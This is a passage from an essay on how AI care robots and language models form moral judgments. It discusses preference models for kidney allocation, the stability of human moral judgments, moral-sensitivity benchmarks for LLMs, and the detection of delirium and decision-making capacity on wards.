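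The models' written reasoning did not reveal which of these had happened. Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model had first chosen inaction both times and then reasoned step by step. The models mentioned moral principles, duties or similar ideas in 61 per cent of the cases that became consistent and 62 per cent of those that switched to action both times. So a nurse who finds a sensible remark about autonomy in a robot's reasoning learns very little about whether the robot would give the same verdict if the question changed.

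### Whether these dispositions are intuitions

In the functional sense, which leaves feeling aside, a machine's moral verdict is an intuition if it is immediate and strong. When a language model answers a moral question at once, it clearly gives a verdict, and it writes no argument first. The calculations that produce the first token may contain something like an argument, but the same could be true of what happens in a nurse's brain.

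Strength is harder to establish. One measure is the probability that the model gives to "wrong" rather than "acceptable" as its next token. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses these probabilities, and ran its five models without reasoning because it could not extract the probabilities after deliberation. Another measure is the confidence that a model reports. In Madur's version of the trolley case, Claude and GPT-5.5 both approved of diverting the trolley, but in the answers he prints, Claude reported a confidence of 3 out of 5 and GPT-5.5 reported 5. Either measure could reflect how people usually write about such cases more than how firmly the model will stick to its verdict. The verdicts mostly stay the same when the model answers again or reasons first, which is more convincing evidence of strength.

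The verdicts also seem to respond to each case as a whole. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI and Human Moral Reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 moral scenarios, and both switched between utilitarian and deontological verdicts depending on the details. No one wrote a rule telling the models when to switch. They seem to have learned it from many examples, much as a nurse does on Haidt's or Railton's account. Their sensitivity to framing doesn't disqualify them, because people's answers to the trolley problem also changed with the wording. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* found that models understood scenarios about free will better than human participants did, but that framing and question order still affected the models' answers too much for philosophers to rely on them.

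However, predicting people's moral judgments is different from making one's own. A sociologist can predict that most people will condemn hiding the tablet, even if she has no objection to it herself. Korotkova and Deviatko (2025), in *Moral Intuitions and Moral Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models (LLMs)*, found that ChatGPT could guess the most popular positions on moral dilemmas but did not reproduce the whole of people's decision-making, with its contradictions. One would expect the same of a good sociologist. The experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues also support this distinction, since a prompt can change a model's moral leanings, whereas an actor who plays a villain doesn't usually change her mind about cruelty.

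This is the best argument against calling the dispositions intuitions, but it depends on a difference between predicting a verdict and holding one, which may not exist in the machine. The sociologist has her own view, which shows in what she does when nobody has asked for a prediction. If a trained model has no other view, and gives the same verdict when it advises, plays a different part and acts, then its predictions can't be distinguished from views of its own. A verdict that stable would be an intuition in the functional sense, even though it began as a guess about what people write. Whether it came from the right considerations is a separate question about moral competence, covered in the later section on clinical tests.

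Some of the verdicts probably are that stable, such as the refusal to help someone who openly intends harm, but others are not. If a model still answers "no" when the question is reworded so that "no" means the opposite, its answer is better described as a habit than as an intuition about deer or tablets. GPT-5's condemnation of harmless taboos is somewhere in between, because the model expressed it consistently but often didn't act on it. By Cecchini and colleagues' definition, a strong intuition inclines a person to act on it, so the condemnation would count as a weak intuition at most.

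This leaves open whether a particular model has an intuition about hiding the tablet in the yoghurt. Someone could find out by asking the model about the case with and without reasoning, then giving it the chance to hide the tablet. Even then, the model would have a clear written description of the woman's refusal and confusion, whereas a robot on the ward would have to notice them for itself.

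## Whose moral judgments a machine should learn from

A language model learns about hiding tablets in yoghurt entirely from people, so it can learn their mistakes, just as METHAD could learn an ethics committee's. Anyone who trains a care robot must therefore decide whose judgments are good enough to learn from, and what to do when good judges disagree.

### How steady moral judgments are

Wording can change people's moral judgments about medicine, just as it changed their answers about the runaway trolley. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, a survey experiment, found effects large enough to matter for policy. It suggests that describing a suffering patient and her right to decide for herself raises support for assisted dying, while words such as "killing" and "suicide" lower it. In *Surrogacy and Adoption*, people were asked about a couple's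 plan to have others produce a child for them to raise. More people supported the plan when those others were called a "donor" and a "surrogate" than when it was described in plain words. A daughter who asks a robot to "mix in" her mother's tablet may likewise get more sympathy than one who asks it to "trick" her mother.

A person's verdict on a case can also depend on which cases she judged before it. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* discusses a charitable interpretation by Kumar and Campbell, who cite such order effects as evidence that people reason about consistency. Someone who has just approved of one act may see that she should approve of a similar one. But if the opposite order would have led her to condemn both, a machine that learned from her has learned a verdict that depends on the order of the questions. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* reports that judgments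 of a single case also vary with whether people hear first about a person's intention or about the harm he did.

Some people change their verdicts when they answer the same moral question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, mention an experiment on whether someone should sacrifice a few lives to save more, in which 8 to 20 per cent of people switched sides. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, researchers secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to a moral survey, and many did not notice. If they had felt strongly about the question, the reversed answer should have felt wrong, so a survey answer may not always record an intuition.

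Prejudice about social groups can distort judgments too, and it seems to vary with a person's surroundings. Cecchini and colleagues cite evidence that seeing pictures of admired African Americans strongly reduces people's implicit bias. Such bias might influence moral judgments indirectly, by affecting how readily a nurse believes that a patient from another group understands what he is refusing.

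### Whether evolution undermines moral judgments

A more general doubt is about where moral judgments come from. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate it with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

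Evolutionary debunking arguments apply this reasoning to morality. Their premise is that natural selection shaped our values but did not select for true ones. Sharon Street argues that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce, so our values are very unlikely to match those truths. Joyce thinks that our moral capacity evolved because it fostered cooperation. If this fully explains why people have moral beliefs, the explanation doesn't require any moral truths.

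These arguments are global, meaning they threaten all moral beliefs. They are little use to someone designing a care robot, because they undermine the belief that tricking the woman with the yoghurt is wrong as much as the belief that it is fine. Local arguments, which target only some values, could make a practical difference. Greene claims that deontological values, such as a strict objection to deception, have less justification than consequentialist ones. If so, the robot's designers should give less weight to avoiding deception and more to protecting the woman's heart. Others use local arguments against selfishness, the desire for retribution, or the habit of favouring our own species.

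The usual reply to debunking arguments is that if natural selection discredits moral beliefs, it may discredit many other beliefs as well. Greene would also have to explain why it does not discredit concern for people's welfare. It can also be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large part of what one believes.

Street's answer is constructivism, the view that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. Nobody worries that evolution has misled us about etiquette, because our attitudes settle what good manners are. Dale and Saad think constructivism gives only partial protection against this worry. Constructivists usually want to allow that people make moral mistakes, so they measure beliefs against what people would accept after reflection with full information. Someone's belief that wasting food is always wrong might fail this test because she would reject it after learning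 about its evolutionary origins.

Moral judgments that people have learned from experience and argument seem less vulnerable. If Sauer is right, a nurse's intuition about giving patients hidden medicine comes in good part from a seminar and ten years on wards, though her reasoning began from values that evolution helped shape.

Dale and Saad argue that anyone training a machine must deal with debunking arguments. They don't claim that these arguments succeed, only that even a doubtful one can reasonably lower a person's confidence in her values. Ordinary human feedback won't teach a machine how to respond, since most people who rate answers have no training in these arguments and experts disagree about them. A capable machine could also come across the arguments after its training and change its values. Dale and Saad would prefer a machine that changes its values too little to one that changes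 them too much, as long as people can still correct it, because a powerful machine that wrongly abandoned good values could cause a catastrophe.

### From a survey to a formula

Kidney allocation shows how a machine might learn from ordinary people's judgments without copying all their faults. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who had to decide at three in the morning which of his patients would get the kidney of someone who had just died in a car crash. He had only a few minutes, too little time to read their charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong, who doubts that anyone should rely on unchecked intuitions, wants a program that predicts what such a surgeon would decide if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial.

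Researchers first ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should or should not affect who gets a kidney. They then clarify vague answers, merge duplicates and add features that ethicists consider relevant. They show the revised list to new people, who can add or remove items. In early surveys, almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success. A large majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and whether a patient had children or elderly relatives to support.

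People seem to be better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each one matters, so the next step is to show them pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as an older patient who has waited longer and a younger one who has children, and ask who should get the kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also let people choose a coin toss instead, which helps to show which differences people consider too small to matter.

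In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) made eight imaginary patients by combining two ages, two levels of drinking before diagnosis and two states of health. Then 289 people on an online platform chose between the patients in each of the 28 possible pairs, which gave 8,092 choices.

To turn these choices into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each pair as a contest. If patients i and j have scores pᵢ and pⱼ, the probability that someone chooses i is:

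P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices. Only the ratios between scores matter, so Freedman and colleagues set the highest score to 1.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other major illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
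| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Between the 30-year-old who had five drinks a day and the 70-year-old who had one a month, neither with any other major illness, the model predicts that about 60% of people would choose the younger patient (0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) ≈ 0.60).

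Developers train language models with reward models that use the same formula. If each reward r is the natural logarithm of a score p, then 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) equals p_A / (p_A + p_B). Here the two rewards would be −2.27 and −2.66, and their difference of 0.39 again gives 0.60. A chatbot's preference for one answer about the yoghurt over another may therefore come from the same kind of calculation as this preference for a younger patient.

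The scores reflect how consistently people chose each patient, not how much a life is worth. The top patient's score is more than four times the next one's because people almost always chose him, and Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving him four times as important. They used the scores only to break ties between plans that gave kidneys to the same number of people. In simulations, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients of every type, while the version using the scores matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. These results depended mainly on the ranking, since replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made very little difference.

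### Correcting for bias and ignorance

Freedman and colleagues recorded what people chose. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also want to know what people would choose if they were better informed and less biased, as an "ideal observer" would be. They take the idea partly from the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who thought the public would reject the death penalty if people knew more about it.

To reduce bias, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave out the features that people reject. This may not be enough, because a postcode can indicate a patient's race or wealth. So they would also check whether black and white patients who are otherwise alike get kidneys equally often, and correct the model if they don't. To measure the effect of ignorance, they would give some people more information than others and compare their choices. They would look for confusion by varying how many features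 people have to compare. Someone who gives great weight to a feature when considering nine but not when considering three may be overwhelmed, though Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that she may instead be responding sensibly to the context.

They argue that these corrections apply people's own standards, since most people agree that moral judgments should not depend on ignorance or prejudice. This works well for race, which nearly everyone wants to exclude, but less well for whether someone has children. Some people think that a parent's death harms more people, while others think it unfair to penalise the childless, so calling either view a bias would mean taking a side.

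The corrected model is meant to advise the surgeon, not replace him. If its answer matches his, he can be more confident, and if it doesn't, he has a reason to think again or ask someone. This could catch a mistake he makes because he is tired, but it would be less likely to catch one he makes every day, because the model would have learned it from him.

### Whether people repeat their choices

Most surveys of this kind ask each question once. Boerstler and colleagues asked people about the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the patients and their features. In the larger of their two studies, three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer and three did not. The 52 people who completed enough of the study gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time for the obvious pairs, but only 86 to 88 per cent of the time for the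 other three. Only five people never changed their answer to any repeated pair.

People's inconsistency depended on how close the decision was. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, people tended to be least consistent about the disputed pairs in which their own model gave the two patients similar scores. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the inconsistency, since people were 99 per cent consistent on one obvious pair that differed in all five features. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it either, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

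People's judgments were very steady in the clear cases, which supports Bedke's reply to Sinnott-Armstrong that unreliable answers in some cases do not discredit every moral belief. But a machine is most useful in the close cases, where its training data would also be worst.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Some also seemed to change how they decided. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each session, models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

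Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices. The networks' prediction error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. A language model trained on everyone's choices together predicted choices less accurately than the personal models for every group, though it was also a different kind of model.

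Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, in which case a machine should learn from their earlier choices, or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone and must also ask people for their reasons.

### What the choices leave out

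Many studies work out a patient's score from her features. The model then has this form:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)

Here A_F and B_F are the two patients' values for a feature F, such as the number of children, and β_F is the weight a person gives that feature. The formula assumes that each additional child counts equally, so a fourth child counts in a patient's favour as much as the first.

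*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans, which suggest that many people don't think this way. Half of the interviewees used thresholds or something similar. For some, it mattered whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others began to count waiting time only at around five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Several ignored small differences.

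People could also agree that a feature mattered and disagree about why. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because he might not look after the new kidney, and others because they blamed him for his behaviour. These groups might make the same choices throughout a survey and then disagree about a patient who gave up drinking ten years ago. A model that had learned only from their choices could not predict that disagreement. A similar problem would arise if nurses all refused to hide a tablet, some because it is deceptive and others because crushing it might alter its effect. They would then disagree about hiding a medicine that is safe to crush.

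Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgments. A survey that forces a choice would record a doubtful answer the same way as a firm one. Twenty people are too few to establish how common any of this is, but a single person who uses a threshold is enough to show that the linear formula doesn't fit everyone. Keswani and colleagues think that a good model should capture people's considered rules and leave out the noise in how they apply them.

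### Filtering and justifying intuitions

Cecchini and colleagues would collect a narrower kind of judgment, moral intuitions as they define them, because these tend to be more stable than passing preferences. Researchers would measure confidence in controlled experiments, for instance by asking how right an answer feels. They would collect intuitions about both particular cases and general principles, and give neither priority.

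Researchers can filter out some biased intuitions during the experiment. Warning people that the wording may influence them can reduce framing effects, and asking them to consider the opposite answer can reduce overconfidence. Researchers then try to justify the remaining intuitions by connecting them with principles, evidence and moral theories. They should do this in public, because people find flaws in other people's arguments more easily than in their own.

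The Boerstler results fit the expectation that confident judgments are stable, at least if people felt sure about the obvious pairs. But the results also mean that a researcher who kept only strong, stable judgments would probably discard many of those about the disputed patients. Similarly, a care robot trained only on such judgments might learn not to force a tablet into a patient's mouth, but learn nothing about whether to hide it in yoghurt.

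Cecchini and colleagues also expect people to become more cooperative when they think morally, because cultures everywhere seem to regard helping one's group, returning favours and sharing fairly as good. Joyce starts from a similar idea, that morality evolved to help people cooperate, but concludes we should distrust morality. The two positions are compatible because Cecchini and colleagues call a method reliable if it leads to AI that benefits people, whether or not it tracks moral truths independent of us. But cooperation within a group can be unfair to outsiders, so it cannot be the only test.

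Julian Savulescu, who has criticized METHAD, and his colleagues propose a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Researchers survey public attitudes and check them for prejudice. Policymakers then look for an overlapping consensus, a policy that both these attitudes and the major ethical theories support, even if for different reasons. If the public and several theories all opposed hiding medicine from patients who can decide for themselves, a hospital would have good grounds for a rule against it.

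On this view, public intuitions can help justify a policy if they meet certain conditions. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* criticizes Savulescu and colleagues for treating public values and moral theory as two separate sources of justification. In its own version of reflective equilibrium, all considered judgments belong to one process. It cites Guy Kahane's argument that a considered judgment from the public deserves the same weight as a philosopher's. This seems fairer, though a survey can show that many people share a judgment, which a philosopher thinking alone cannot.

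### Experts, patients and the public

The moral judgments a machine learns depend on the people it learns from. In work that Keswani and colleagues review, ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. Kidney specialists gave priority to patients' health and wanted policymakers to deal with the social questions. Patients and transplant recipients in Britain and Australia thought both medical features and personal ones, such as age, were relevant, but disagreed about how to balance fairness against the benefit of each transplant.

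Experts know more of the facts. Someone who has to decide how much skin cancer in remission should count needs a doctor to tell her the prognosis. But Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it matters that a patient has small children. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that because the public pays for public hospitals, it has some right to have its values represented, and that people may lose trust in a hospital that ignores those values.

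In the tablet case, a pharmacist would know best what happens after a missed dose, and experienced nurses would know how often coaxing works. Neither has special authority on how bad it is to find a tablet in one's food. Patients who have found one can describe that better, but a survey of current patients might leave out those too confused to answer, who are also the most likely to have had medicine hidden in their food.

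### Disagreement that survives

No filter will make everyone agree. Cecchini and colleagues call a disagreement a "reasonable intuition conflict" when both sides favour a cooperative solution, neither is biased, and both have good reasons. They would leave such conflicts to politics, so different countries might settle them differently. This is a sensible way to choose a hospital's policy, but an engineer who trains a robot before the politicians have decided must still decide how to handle the conflicting answers.

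The simplest option is to train one model on everyone's judgments, but this can hide what people think. Suppose that 60 people in 100 always choose the younger patient and the other 40 always choose the one who drank less. The pooled model would give a 0.60 probability of choosing a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker, which could be misread as the typical person being almost undecided when everyone has a firm view. If the machine then always chose the more likely answer, the views of the 40 would have no effect on this decision.

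Pooling can also produce a preference that fits nobody. Suppose that three equal groups of nurses rank the robot's options from best to worst as follows:

- wait an hour, persuade her, fetch a nurse
- persuade her, fetch a nurse, wait an hour
- fetch a nurse, wait an hour, persuade her.

Two thirds of the nurses prefer waiting to persuading, two thirds prefer persuading to fetching a nurse, and two thirds prefer fetching a nurse to waiting. Each nurse's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can represent this cycle. The best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. A reward model of this kind would therefore rate the options as equally good, although every nurse has a clear favourite.

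Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would avoid some of this by fitting a separate model to each person and then combining the models. A doctor using the adviser could then learn how many of her colleagues would disagree with her and which features they weigh differently. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say it is unclear which of the competing ways to combine the models into one decision is best.

Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only if most or all of them agree. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense. An argument that misleads one of them may not mislead the others. However, three copies of one model may share many errors, so giving them different roles would not be enough. Dale and Saad also mention using different training data or designs.

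Their proposal assumes that doing nothing for a while is safer than acting wrongly, which they accept is false in combat or on a motorway. It is true on the ward the first evening, when a deadlocked parliament would leave the tablet in its cup and do little harm, but a deadlock could be dangerous by the third evening.

The tablet case is easier than kidney allocation in one respect, because it mainly concerns one woman, whereas patients compete for kidneys and a hospital needs a single policy for all of them. If she told the ward last year that she would rather miss a dose than have anyone trick her, her own judgment matters more than what 60 per cent of the public would choose. People still disagree about how much more it matters once she is confused.

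## Noticing which facts matter morally

The woman's earlier wish not to be tricked can affect the robot's verdict only if the robot knows about it. Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant facts in a situation when nobody has already selected them. With MedEthEx and METHAD, the people who entered the numbers made this selection, and anyone who types the tablet case into a language model has already done most of it. A machine without moral sensitivity could reason well from the wrong facts, or fail to notice that there was anything to decide.

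### How a written case gives the answer away

On a real ward, the television might be on and the patient in the next bed might want a blanket. The robot holds out a pill, and the woman says "not that one" and looks out of the window. Her daughter, putting on her coat, mentions that at home it always goes in the yoghurt. Nobody has used the words "refuse", "confused" or "hide". The written version of the case includes those words, so its reader starts with much of the scene already interpreted.

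In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) use the term "pre-highlighting" for the ways a test case signals which facts matter morally. Writers of test cases keep the details that are obviously morally important and leave out distractions such as the weather. They use loaded words like "steal" or "lie", and present the story as a dilemma that ends in a choice. Readers also expect a storyteller to mention only what matters, so they can safely assume that every detail included is relevant.

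Two of their test cases, both about unplanned pregnancies, differ in whether they mention pressure. In the first, taken from an earlier collection, a man "insists on" an abortion because the couple are short of money, and the question is whether the woman should "succumb to the financial pressures". In the second, which is new, a pregnant 15-year-old has a boyfriend who wants her to have an abortion, a father who is unhappy about the baby, and friends and relatives who disagree. This case describes the day as calm and warm but doesn't mention pressure, so the reader has to wonder whether the girl is free to make up her own mind.

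### People and models on tidy and untidy cases

Kilov and colleagues tested five abilities:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
- judging how important each one is
- explaining why each one matters
- combining these reasons into a conclusion
- recognising what further information would help.

The researchers began with 12 published cases, three from each of four collections. Six models answered questions about all 12: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Twenty-two members of the public answered questions about three cases each. The researchers then chose the best human answer to each case, but used the first answer from each model because a model's answers were much alike. Another 590 people each saw pairs of answers to five cases and chose the better one for each ability. The questions called the writer of each answer a "participant",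 even if it was a model.

The team then wrote 12 new cases that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. In one, which never mentions child neglect, a volunteer called Ethan visits a house to see whether it would suit a rescue cat. It has rained, dogs are barking, and boxes cover the floors. The three children are thin, have holes in their clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the house is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The question is what, if anything, Ethan should do next.

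Twelve professional philosophers and a new group of 22 members of the public answered these cases, though the team used answers from only nine of the philosophers. This time there were 586 assessors.

The table lists the models whose answers differed significantly from the public's. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, on a logarithmic scale where the public scores 0. A score of 0.33 means that assessors would prefer the model's answer to the public's about 58 per cent of the time, and −0.35 means about 41 per cent.

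| Ability | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying features | GPT-4o 0.33, o1 0.24, DeepSeek 0.17, Claude 0.14 | Claude −0.35, Gemini −0.21, DeepSeek −0.14 |
| Judging importance | GPT-4o 0.28, o1 0.25, Claude 0.18 | Claude −0.34, Gemini −0.17 |
| Explaining why they matter | GPT-4o 0.18 | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 0.20 | None |
| Recognising missing information | DeepSeek 0.22, Llama 0.20, GPT-4o 0.17, Gemini 0.16 | Gemini ahead |

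On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five abilities. On the new cases, Claude and DeepSeek went from being better than the public at identifying morally relevant features to being worse, while GPT-4o and o1 were no longer better but did not become worse. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the abilities. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help people notice things, or perhaps assessors without that training could not tell when it did.

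Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning. That seems right for these models, but it is less clear why they did worse on the new cases. Those cases contained more clutter, and the models could not have seen them in training, so either difference might explain the result. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, had also rewritten the new cases. The human answers came from different people in each experiment, and if the second group wrote better answers, every model would have looked worse. Both experiments favored the public by choosing the best human answers. That doesn't explain the change, but it means that a typical person may notice no more than these models did.

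The assessors had no answer key either. In the first experiment, an average of 72 per cent of those who compared the same two answers agreed about which was better. Groups of eight people choosing at random would average about 64 per cent, so the agreement was above chance but weak. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in writing style may have influenced the assessors, and that a model's list of features affects its later answers. The models explained the features they had listed themselves about as well as people did, but explaining a minor point well doesn't make up for missing the children's hunger.

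Both experiments also told the models to look for morally relevant features, so neither tested whether a model would notice a moral problem when asked only whether the house was suitable for a cat.

### Newer models

Kilov and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. More recent studies have tested how well models handle irrelevant details, though without comparing the models with people.

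*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of emotional distractions by putting short passages about, for example, a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before unrelated moral questions. In cases with a clear right answer, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. Neutral and pleasant passages also lowered its score, so the mood of the text explained only part of the drop. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, was steadier, and its judgments of other people's conduct did not change significantly on either of the two sets of cases that tested this.

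Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). They used GPT-5.4 to write 1,000 moral cases, then added irrelevant details, some of Shaw's emotional passages or an unrelated chat. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 itself, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the added text. A program then scored how similar the two lists were in meaning. The models' average scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with an average of 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about.

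This is good evidence that irrelevant text does not easily mislead current models, but weaker evidence that they notice what matters. As Kilov and colleagues point out, a model that gave the same vague list for every case would score perfectly. The score could also hide an important omission. Suppose irrelevant text makes a model drop one of the ten features it had listed. If the other nine still match at 0.86 and the dropped one matches at only 0.61, the average is 0.835, which looks fine even if the dropped feature was the patient's refusal.

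The choice of cases also made the task easier. The team rejected any case with too few moral words and, among the rest, preferred those with the clearest moral vocabulary. The earlier study criticised this kind of pre-highlighting. A model that can pick out "betrayed" in a page of small talk may still fail to identify what is wrong in Ethan's story, where nobody uses such a word.

### Confusion that comes and goes

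A robot on a ward would start with sounds, images, the patient's record and whatever people told it, rather than a page of text.

The woman in the tablet case seems slightly confused tonight. One possible cause is delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention, awareness and thinking. It fluctuates through the day, according to *A qualitative study of geriatric specialist nurses' experiences to navigate delirium*, and it is common. *Prevalence of delirium among older nursing home residents* reports an average of 18.8 per cent across studies ranging from 1.0 to 57.9 per cent, and cites a figure of 23.6 per cent for older people in hospital.

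To notice it, the robot would need to listen to how well she follows a conversation and compare this with how she was that morning or the day before. A robot that saw her only when it brought her evening tablets might mistake her evening state for her normal one.

Staff often miss delirium, especially in quiet patients. In *Investigation into detection and treatment rates of hyperactive and hypoactive delirium*, the day team on intensive care and high-dependency wards had detected 13 of 17 cases in agitated patients, but only 4 of 15 in subdued patients. These numbers are small, but other studies also found that staff miss delirium. *Detection of delirium by nurses among long-term care residents with dementia*, from 2008, found that bedside nurses had detected it in only 14 of 109 residents. *Delirium in German Nursing Homes* explains that people in nursing homes often wrongly attribute a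 sudden change to a resident's existing dementia. *Intervention of Coordination by Liaison Nurse* cites a study in which doctors, distracted by symptoms such as pain, missed delirium in 46 per cent of cancer patients.

Hospital staff don't always check whether a patient is confused. *"Pleasantly confused" and missed opportunities for delirium recognition*, an audit of hospital records, identified 316 inpatients with risk factors for delirium. Staff had screened about a third of them with a standard short test and recorded a diagnosis of delirium in three. The audit can't show how many of the 316 were delirious, or what staff noticed without writing it down. But the phrase "pleasantly confused" suggests how a patient can escape attention. A confused patient who smiles and swallows whatever the robot brings may be no more able to consent than the woman who refused the tablet, but her compliance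 wouldn't trigger a rule about refusals.

Software can help staff decide which patients to check for delirium. *Daily Automated Prediction of Delirium Risk in Hospitalized Patients* describes models that use a patient's age, gender, laboratory results, vital signs and medicines to predict whether the patient will screen positive in the next 24 hours. A hospital already uses a similar system, and *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* reports that its introduction was associated with a fourfold rise in the detection rate, based on 7,023 admissions in which staff had assessed the patient. The software may not have caused all of that rise.

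Either system could alert the robot that the woman is at high risk today, but it could not determine whether she understood what the robot had just said about her tablet. A bedside assessment with a standard test remains the reference standard for diagnosis, according to *Population-based incidence rate of in-hospital delirium in older adults in Norway*.

Even a correct diagnosis of delirium would not show whether she can make this decision. Staff often miss incapacity as well. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* cites research in which 26 per cent of medical inpatients lacked decision-making capacity, and clinicians recognised this in only 42 per cent of them. It also cites a study by Linda Ganzini and colleagues, who found that doctors commonly make the opposite mistake of treating any cognitive impairment as incapacity.

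In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, 52 of 195 patients on acute medical wards could not consent. This was obvious for 38 of them, who were unconscious, unable to communicate or too impaired to recall their own name or date of birth, and a robot could probably recognise most of these cases. Psychiatric assessment identified the other 14 among the remaining 157 patients, about one in eleven. The woman with the tablet is more like these 157, most of whom could decide for themselves.

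### Pressure, questions and old wishes

The daughter's remark about the yoghurt could be a useful tip, a plea from someone frightened for her mother, or part of a long quarrel about who is in charge. To tell these apart, the robot would need to know what she says to her mother as well as what she says to the robot, and whether her mother answers differently once the daughter has left. It could easily miss pressure applied before it entered the room, or see pressure where there is none, since a daughter who knows her mother well may sound bossy and be right. There seems to be much less evidence on how often staff miss family pressure than on how often they miss delirium, so nobody should assume that a robot could learn to recognise it from their notes.

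When the woman says "Not that one", she might be refusing the tablet, or she might be asking why its colour has changed. To tell which, the robot would need her exact words, the look of her usual tablets and the pharmacy's record of the new supplier. If its software sorts every reply into "accepted" or "refused", the nurse who reads the log later will see only a refusal. The woman may not explain this herself, because she may not realise that the colour matters to anyone else. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which examines people's conversations with chatbots about their health, notes that patients seldom give all the necessary details at first, partly because they don't know which ones are important. One person asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said there was nothing to act on.

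Her wish never to be tricked might be in a formal document, or in one line that a night nurse typed 14 months ago. A robot that read only the medicines chart would miss it, and one that had the whole record might still overlook it. Titlestad, Haugarvoll and colleagues (2024), in *Delirium is frequently underdiagnosed among older hospitalised patients*, found that clinicians often failed to diagnose delirium even when the information was in the record. If nobody wrote her wish down, the robot won't find it in the record, but it should not conclude that she has no view.

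### Asking for what is missing

A nurse who didn't know why the woman had refused would ask her, and it takes moral judgment to see that the answer matters. If the woman says the tablet is the wrong colour, the nurse should explain. If she says she has thought about it for months and wants no more heart drugs, the nurse has a reason to respect her refusal. If she says the staff are poisoning her, someone should assess her capacity. A nurse who could not see that these answers support different verdicts would have no reason to ask this question instead of an irrelevant one.

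*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure for ordinary health questions. Before a language model replies, the software lists the hypotheses that fit what the patient has said, finds the missing facts that would distinguish between them, and works out how each possible answer would narrow the list.

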